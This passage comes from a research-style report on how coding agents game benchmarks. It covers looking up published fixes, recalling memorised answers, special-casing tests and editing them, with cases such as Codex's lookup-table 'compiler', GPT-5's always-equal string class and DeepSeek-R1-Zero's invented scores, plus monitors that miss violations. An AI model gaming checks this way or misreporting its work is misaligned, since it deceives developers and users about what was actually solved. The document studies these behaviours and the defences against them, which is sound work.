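| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points here but less than 1 point in Cursor's test on the same benchmark, even though Cursor also blocked web access. Differences in the harness and prompt probably explain much of the gap. Gupta and colleagues' harness encourages models to use their tools heavily, and Jain notes that attempts at reward hacking increased when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping.

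Still, removing later commits lowers scores in several independent tests. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing them. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, though each result comes from a single run.

### Where research ends and copying begins

Programmers routinely search the web and read old commits. If the maintainers have already fixed a bug in a company's software, an engineer should find that fix and use it. Looking up a fix can therefore be the best way for a coding agent to help a user, even though it spoils a benchmark.

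Adams and colleagues give a harder example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. One task involves path tracing, which creates realistic images by simulating how light travels. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small path tracer, on its author's website. The task was inspired by smallpt but was not a direct copy, so the agent still had to adapt what it found. The Poolside team did not dismiss this as cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important part of software engineering.

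Another Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to work out the moves in a video of the adventure game Zork I. GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for a written list of those moves. That list would replace the work the task was meant to test, whereas smallpt supplied only a starting point.

For repair tasks, the date of the bug is a useful cutoff for what an agent may look up. A programmer working at the time could have read the documentation, earlier commits and other projects, but not the later fix. The cutoff is imperfect, because an old commit can also contain the answer if the bug was repaired before and then returned. But a harness can enforce it, and it allows most ordinary research.

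### Weighing the remedies

Removing later commits takes little effort and leaves most legitimate work unaffected, but it is easy to do incompletely. The *Claw-SWE-Bench* team found that the software preparing its environments had removed later commits only from the Python repositories. In the others, it had removed the link to GitHub but left those commits on the disk. Cursor's strict harness avoids such mistakes by deleting the whole history, but agents then also lose earlier commits that might explain why the code is written as it is. Gupta and colleagues keep those earlier commits, which seems better unless programmers had fixed the same bug before.

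Restricting the network matters more for strong models, since Opus 4.8 found far more fixes on the web than in the local history. It also has greater drawbacks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bans web retrieval, which leaves the agent unable to open the links or images that some issues contain. The evaluation also bans the usual commands for reading history. Where it cannot disable them, it marks a successful attempt as failed if the agent used one, even if only to read old commits for background.

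A list of approved websites is a reasonable compromise, but it should also restrict package versions. A harness could offer only releases that predate the fix, which would let agents install software without giving them the answer. The harness should enforce these limits itself, because agents have sometimes gone beyond the environment their developers intended.

Explicit instructions help less. Poolside added a sentence to its prompts telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy them from elsewhere in the repository. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to reward hacking, this reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. METR's prompts against cheating on its fine-tuning task also failed to solve the problem. The instruction is still worth including because it makes clear what counts as cheating and gives a fair basis for penalising it.

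Instructions can also make lookups much more common. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to check the commit history before editing any file, its score in the published environments rose from 51.4 to 66.8 percent. With later commits removed, it had scored 49.7 percent under the normal prompt. Checking the history is sensible advice for real projects, so a developer might give that instruction and unintentionally raise the benchmark score by 15 points.

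Tasks from private repositories let agents use the web normally without inflating their scores, because the fixes have not been published there. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers its internal benchmark, CursorBench. However, outsiders cannot easily check the tasks or repeat the results, so private benchmarks are more useful for guiding a company's own training than for comparing companies.

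Developers can also create new tasks by changing existing code, but this can leave traces of the answer. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the original tests checked the result. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a tool that checks whether code uses the right kinds of data. It worked out the cache's file format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and output. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct an interface to outside software.

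Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents and treats them as reward hacking. In the first case, the signature did not contain the function's code, so Composer still had to write it. Recovering the signature may even be necessary if the tests call the function by name and the task does not specify its inputs. Developers who create tasks this way can reduce the problem by stating the required interface in the task, deleting caches and compiled files, and rebuilding the environment from the remaining source code.

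## Models that recall memorised answers

A strict harness can stop an agent from looking up a published fix, but it cannot remove an answer that the model memorised earlier in training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model earns the same reward whether it recalls the answer or derives it. Recall is also harder to detect than a lookup, because a lookup requires a command that a monitor can find in the trajectory, while a model can write a plausible derivation for an answer it has memorised.

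### How answers get into a model

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, rarely requires anyone to train on a test deliberately. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and public code that include well-known benchmarks, worked solutions and the software projects that supplied the tasks. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The Stack v2 contained all 12 repositories used in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9 percent of the fixes. Such collections tend to include recent copies of each project, so they contain the repaired code even if they leave out the history of changes.

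Reinforcement learning teaches a model few new answers, but it can make the model use memorised ones more often. Similarly, it reinforces copying when copying is more reliable than solving the problem.

### Completing half a problem

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised well-known mathematics problems by giving them the first part of each problem and letting them continue. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

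The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 percent.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when shown only part of each question, but only 2 percent of those in LiveMathBench, which was new at the time. Memorisation is by far the most likely explanation for such a large difference. The test is weaker when the model sees more of the problem, because some endings are predictable. With 80 percent visible, both models completed 5 percent of the LiveMathBench problems.

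### Training with correct, random and wrong rewards

Other researchers had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the reward had nothing to do with correctness. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model with a random reward, which each attempt had a 50 percent chance of getting, and separately with a reward for matching the model's own most common wrong answer. Both rewards noticeably raised its MATH-500 score. The same rewards did little for Llama or made it worse.

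If the improvement came from memory, it should disappear on problems that the model cannot have seen. The team therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It trained the model on 700 five-step problems and, in separate runs, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. Many answers were long decimals that a model would almost never match exactly, so the team gave partial credit for close answers:

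r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns 0.798.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards or rewards for common wrong answers, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, where better answers scored lower, performance quickly collapsed.

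These results fit the memory explanation, but the new problems were also a different kind of task, plain arithmetic instead of word problems. New word problems of similar difficulty would have made a cleaner comparison. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from learning the expected format. The untrained model scored much higher without the chat template, the standard wrapper for conversations, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored that score.

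Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical setting of 20 percent, a token that starts at 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. Above that range, rewards no longer push the probability up, but penalties still push it down. Below it, the reverse is true. Random rewards and penalties otherwise cancel out, so the token tends to stay within its range. But for a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push at the top never occurs and the token becomes more likely on balance. This applies to any token that starts above about 0.83. Tokens in memorised answers often do, but so do tokens in the steps of a sound method that the model knows well, so clipping alone does not show that the model is using memory.

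Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism that recalls memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied activations, layer by layer, from a version trained on misleading rewards into the original model, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall. They could raise or lower scores on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. Training raised scores on LiveMathBench slightly, but the gains were on the same questions whichever reward they used, so they suspect that the model had only learned the format.

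Their method treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it could also include questions where only the answer's format made the difference. MinervaMath had one of the largest gains from misleading rewards, even though Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in the earlier test. Either the model had memorised the answers without the problems' wording, or much of that gain had another cause.

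### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: contamination and faulty tests, which can reject correct solutions.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to implement it.

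To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strongest cases, and people also reviewed those cases.

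All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and a request for the text. It reproduced details of the description and the complete fix, including the line numbers. This is very hard to explain without memory.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence saying that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It named the right function and gave the exact new condition. The hint makes half of that condition easy to guess, but the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
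- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. These were the old lines that the fix deleted, which any agent working on the task can read. The example shows that the model had seen the project, but it is weaker evidence of a memorised solution.

OpenAI gives no contamination rate for any model. The determined questioning used in the audit may also extract more than a model recalls during an ordinary attempt. Even so, OpenAI found that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it, because they knew details missing from the description. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, so even modest differences in exposure could explain much of the rise.

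OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same questioning produced fewer and milder cases of contamination on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, a separate problem from contamination.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked each to name a file that the fix had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 did best, at 76 percent. On other popular projects, the abstract gives a maximum of 53 percent, but a chart in the paper shows one model at 56 percent.

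The averages below come from the chart. The last column leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements, because these can reveal the answer.

| Source of the issues | Best model | Average of ten models | Average without such hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
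| Other popular projects | 56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues infer two kinds of memory, one of individual tasks and one of the 12 projects in the benchmark. The averages support the first much better than the second. If the models knew those 12 projects unusually well, they should also do better on newer issues from them, but they do no better on those than on issues from other projects. Their advantage is mostly limited to the older tasks in the benchmark, and some of it may not come from memory, since the newer issues may be harder to locate.

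In another test, the models were given the code just before each passage changed by the fix and had to write what came next. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12 to 32 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model. The paper does not report this test for newer tasks, so it is unclear how many of the passages were easy to predict without memorisation.

### What each test can prove

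| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a partial problem | The model has very probably seen the text | Whether it relies on that memory when it gets the whole problem |
| Using problems newer than the training data | Success on them does not come from having seen them | Whether a lower score is due to missing memories or harder problems |
| Altering known problems | The model depends on something that the change removed | Whether that was a stored answer, useful knowledge or an easier problem |

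A model that cannot complete a problem may still remember the answer. Comparing its patch with the original fix is an even weaker test of memorisation. A matching patch may only show that the model followed the issue description; *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual study in which the issue contained the full solution in about a third of cases. A model can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of debugging tasks, compared 204 successful patches with the published fixes and found no strong evidence of memorisation, but acknowledges that this comparison cannot rule it out.

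Dates are more useful for identifying answers a model may have memorised. *BenchChecker* flags a task if the model seems to have trained on the project and the fix was still in the code when the training period ended. It left 174 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks unflagged for the benchmark's highest-scoring entry. The entry solved 75 percent of these and 81 percent of the flagged ones. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, it solved 9 of 25 unflagged tasks and 10 of 17 flagged ones.

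Many of the unflagged fixes were in code that programmers later rewrote, so those tasks may be harder. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the scores of 2023 models by as much as 42.5 percent of their original value, but those of some 2025 models by only about 5 percent. The paper attributes this change to better generalisation, but harder remaining tasks could also explain some of it, because weaker models would lose more on them.

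### When a score falls on altered problems

Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 well-known problems, or 80 percent. A tester changes the numbers in every problem, and the model now solves 124, or 62 percent. It is tempting to conclude that the model had memorised the other 36 answers, but there are several innocent explanations:

- The new numbers make the calculations harder.
- Some altered problems are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.
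- The model assumes that the change is a typing error and answers the familiar question.
- The altered problems take longer, and the model reaches its limit on tokens or actions.
- The tester chose problems that the model had already solved, some of them by luck.
- The difference is partly due to chance.

A control helps with several of these. The tester can make the same kind of change to 200 problems that are newer than the training data. If the score on those falls from 60 to 50 percent, the change itself accounts for about 10 points of the original 18-point drop, which leaves 8 for memory. But if the change instead removes a sixth of the successes in each set, the expected score on the altered old problems is 66.7 percent, which leaves less than 5 points for memory. If all four results are independent, the 8-point estimate has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could be due to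 chance.

The tester should also check how many of the 76 wrong answers are the correct answers to the original problems. If 30 are, the model was probably relying on memory in those cases. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports performance losses of more than 50 percent after small changes to the conditions of familiar problems, and interprets the losses as a sign of recitation.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to software in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code without changing what it did. With all these changes together, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest single effect, while rewording the issues had almost none.

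They then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. It solved 19 (17.27 percent) both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes did not make the tasks much harder, but the test is small. If the model had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 issues, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### When knowing the answer is competence

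One reply is that knowing established results is part of being competent. Mathematicians use theorems they did not prove, and companies look for programmers who already know their tools. In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent familiar with Django's names fixed a bug in 37 actions, but needed 217 to reach the same fix after the renaming. That familiarity is valuable to a company that uses Django, and a test that removes it underestimates how useful the model would be there.

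The reply holds when the model will work on similar material and the knowledge would be available in real use. GPT-5.2's memory of edit_only would not be available in real use. It helped because the benchmark's code was older than the model's training data, but a model fixing a new bug can't have seen the release notes of a future version. Private software, meanwhile, is often unlike the material in the benchmark. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple fixes in a few well-known repositories, and that possible contamination makes it uncertain whether the results carry over to closed-source code.

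The reply is weakest when the reward is meant to teach a method. The answer to the question about 2²⁴ is the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1, which is 7. A model that has learned this method can also find the answer for 2³⁶, which is 8, but a model that has only memorised the 7 cannot, even though both earn the same reward on the original problem.

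## Programs that pass the tests without solving the problem

Besides finding or remembering a published fix, a coding agent can earn its reward by writing code that works only for the tested cases or by altering the tests.

Developers reward passed tests because most programs have no better automatic check. A programming task can have many correct solutions that look very different, so a verifier has to run the program and check its behavior. Tests do this in seconds without a human reader. But they cover only some of the possible inputs, and an agent that can read the tests can identify which ones.

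Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime. Six tests check that 2, 7 and 13 are prime and that 1, 9 and 15 are not. This function passes all six:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n in (2, 7, 13):
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

A function meant to identify prime numbers can pass its tests by returning true for the three primes they include and false for every other input. It earns the same reward as a real solution, although it does no arithmetic and gives the wrong answer for 3 if the tests leave that number out. Programmers call this special-casing. Hidden tests expose it only if they include a prime it gets wrong. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the function is wrong on 22 primes and right on the other 78 numbers, so it would pass ten hidden tests on randomly chosen numbers about 8 percent of the time. A single test on a randomly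 chosen prime in that range would catch it 88 percent of the time.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so nobody has to read a passing program to find out whether it is a real solution, as they would with ordinary tests. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with the tests changed to conflict with the written description. In a "one-off" task, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test that 7 is prime might become a test that 7 is not prime. In a "conflicting" task, the original test stays and a second one requires a different result for the same input. The agent is told to put the description first and not to modify the tests, so any pass breaks the rules.

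Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those problems have no standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received feedback after each failure.

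A chart in *ImpossibleBench* shows how often five models passed the one-off SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. These figures are probably a cleaner measure of passing without solving the problem than the one-off results. In a one-off task, an agent may mistake the altered test for a detail that the issue left out, but no consistent program can satisfy two contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems, which have short and exact descriptions.

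The methods differed between developers. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the passes by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object in *EvilGenie* that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when the instructions forbid it. That defence does not cover some other methods. In a Django task whose tests required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the code in a class that compares equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 handled a similar contradiction by counting calls to a function and returning a different database name on the second call.

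### Instructions and access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the contest problems whose tests contradicted their descriptions. All four included an instruction not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85 percent of the tasks. The strictest prompt also included instructions to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code to fit that test. With that prompt, GPT-5 passed 1 percent of the tasks and o3 passed 33 percent.

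METR's prompts against cheating on its fine-tuning task had no comparable effect. A plausible reason is that the strict prompt here described the exact situation and gave the model an acceptable alternative. But strict prompting had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench, where moving from a looser prompt to a strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

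In the SWE-bench runs, the harness also returned the failed tests to any agent whose submission failed and gave it another turn, even if the agent had pointed out the contradiction. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

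Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Read-only tests restored performance on the original tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Opus 4.1. They did not prevent special-casing, because an agent that can read a test can still write code specifically to pass it.

Letting models submit several times with feedback has a similar trade-off. It raised their average pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33 to 38 percent on the conflicting ones.

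### Comparing visible and hidden tests

A developer can also show the agent some tests and keep others for scoring. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 tasks that ask an agent to build software from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

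One of the largest gaps, 97 points, came from a task to build a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. As with Sakana AI's kernels, selection by score was enough to produce this result without any training.

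Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and never built the shared structure the features needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but do not consider it deliberate. The pattern is a good example of effort substitution, because the agents work on the features the visible tests measure and not on what connects them.

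But the gap also includes ordinary failures. Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution should pass both sets of tests, but the hidden tests are harder. A hidden test that uses four features involves six pairs of features. If each pair works together 90 percent of the time, the test passes 53 percent of the time, even if every feature works on its own. A programmer who ran out of time could therefore produce a 47-point gap without cheating.

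The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with less than 10,000 lines of reference code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length is a weak predictor of the gap in any single run, with an R² of 0.21. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, though nearly all models did equally well on the visible tests.

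Improving the visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the database gap shrank from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points and several other gaps barely changed. They conclude that richer tests help a model that can do the work but lacks the signal to do it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

### Difficulty and reinforcement learning

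*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured shortcuts more directly, on tasks that can be solved honestly. The tasks involve processing data, analysing logs, recovering files and speeding up programs. A rule-based program checks the record of each run for known kinds of shortcut, whether or not the final answer is correct.

In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task description did not mention and copied them in two tool calls. Extracting the identifiers from the log takes about eight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

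Thaman tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder variants. The harder variants have more data, misleading extra files and tighter time and memory limits, but allow the same shortcuts. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Overall success | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
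| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so the result supports the idea that models take more shortcuts when an honest solution takes more work.

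Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more violations on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work fails at every level of difficulty, and a violation counts only if the program also passes all the unaltered tests. On a hard task, an agent may be willing to break the rules but still fail those tests, so its violation isn't counted.

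DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text, so comparing them helps show the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement from rewards for correct answers. Thaman's stated sample sizes imply about 275 observations per model, so V3 took one or two shortcuts and R1-Zero about 38, a difference too large to be due to chance.

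It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in all of their later training. The examples used to train V3 may have suppressed shortcuts that R1-Zero's training did not remove. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. The two Claude 4.5 models had no detected shortcuts on the standard tasks, although Thaman says their training also included reinforcement learning.

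Thaman also linked tasks into chains and reported a sharp rise in shortcuts at a length of five, the shortest length at which the agent has to produce something it cannot check for itself. This finding rests on only about five chains, since each model was given five chains of that length, 65 in total, and the average shortcut rate was 8.1 percent.

Thaman made the environment stricter by blocking access to the grader's files, protecting the scoring code, randomising intermediate results and verifying each step. These changes cut the average shortcut rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

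### Detecting gamed tests

Thaman's rules can catch only the routes they describe. Gabor and colleagues compared three more general methods on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The researchers hid 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem, and let agents read and edit the rest. They flagged a program if it passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, if the agent had changed the test files, or if a judge model called the program a shortcut. They then reviewed the flagged programs by hand.

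The researchers ran three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their tables list 14 confirmed reward hacks in total. The hidden tests caught seven. Four others passed every hidden test, and three failed some of the visible tests, so a check limited to apparent successes would have missed those three. The hidden tests also flagged three programs that relied on rough heuristics and four legitimate programs that were too slow or failed on an unusual case.

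Most of the changes to test files were harmless. Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct program had passed, probably because it had learned to clean up temporary files.

GPT-5, used as a judge, detected shortcuts better than the other methods. Among the 290 programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for clearly specified problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known shortcut. It may have missed others, because the researchers reviewed only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged.

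Judges have more trouble catching violations in larger programs. Every pass on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks broke the rules, so they could measure how many violations the judges missed. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of violations on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, Opus 4.1 had to stop Django from using outdated option names, but an altered test still required one of them. Opus kept the old name first, citing backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

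Faulty tests can also lead models to take shortcuts. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. GPT-5 hard-coded expected outputs on four of these nine and on one of the other 145. Sonnet 4 did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues discuss Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports results on a private set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking. On these tasks, Sonnet 4's programs failed the hidden tests 5 percent of the time, while Anthropic's classifier flagged 14 percent. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1 percent. Gabor and colleagues could not establish whether the percentages refer to all attempts or only to those that passed the visible tests. Since the tasks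 are private and Anthropic tested only its own models on them, the figures are useful mainly for comparing Claude models with each other.

### Training tasks that reward wrong solutions

If tests accept ordinary mistakes, an agent can pass them with a wrong solution without looking for a loophole. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) estimated how common this is by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass, then running them. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (about 29 percent). On nine of those tasks, a wrong patch passed in the first round. On the other five, one passed after Claude had seen why its earlier patches failed.

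Rajan audited R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, as well as SWE-bench Verified, which is mainly a benchmark. In R2E-Gym, four of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result rewarded a wrong patch, with only one patch tried per task. The sample is tiny, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 52 percent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but it was counting tasks that are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve, and a clear task can still have tests that are too weak.

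Rajan then looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for difficulty, the submissions passed the weakly tested tasks 14 percentage points more often than the others, with a stated interval of 12 to 16 points. This interval is too narrow because all the submissions attempted the same 14 weak and 35 sound tasks, and adding submissions does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few tasks. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, that uncertainty alone gives a standard error of about 11 points. Weak tests also pass code with unintentional mistakes, so even a reliable difference would not show that models exploit the tests on purpose.

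To repair a task, Rajan had a language model write an extra test meant to reject the wrong patch. A judge model then read the test and predicted whether it would work. Ten of the 11 tasks selected for repair seemed fixed by this measure. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved pairs of test and patch, only one worked as intended. In six, the new test failed on the correct solution, so training on those tasks would have penalized correct solutions.

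Rajan therefore ran each new test on the correct solution before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed this check. The model wrote new tests to replace the rejected ones, and the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Without these retries, it would have repaired 3. The procedure still relies on the judge's opinion that the new test would reject the wrong patch, although running the test on that patch would show whether it does. Rajan did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so the benefit for training is an inference.

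### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can fix the bug, pass sound tests and still be bad work. In March, METR (2026) reported that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches. METR included human-written patches as a baseline and adjusted for how often maintainers reject those. LeadDev puts the rejection rate at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

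According to daily.dev's summary of the results, the reasons included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. Some patches also failed at their main task, which is closer to the problem of weak tests in Rajan's audit. Poor code quality is closer to the unmeasured quality in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since a readable patch that follows the project's conventions scores no higher on the tests than a clumsy one.

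METR warns against treating the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on the agents' ability. A human programmer would get comments from the maintainers and revise the patch, but the agents could not. A review of finished models also cannot show that training on tests made their code worse. Models may write clumsy patches because they have not learned to write better ones.

### How to count a run that cheats

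Evaluators have to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated, and the decision can determine the result. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

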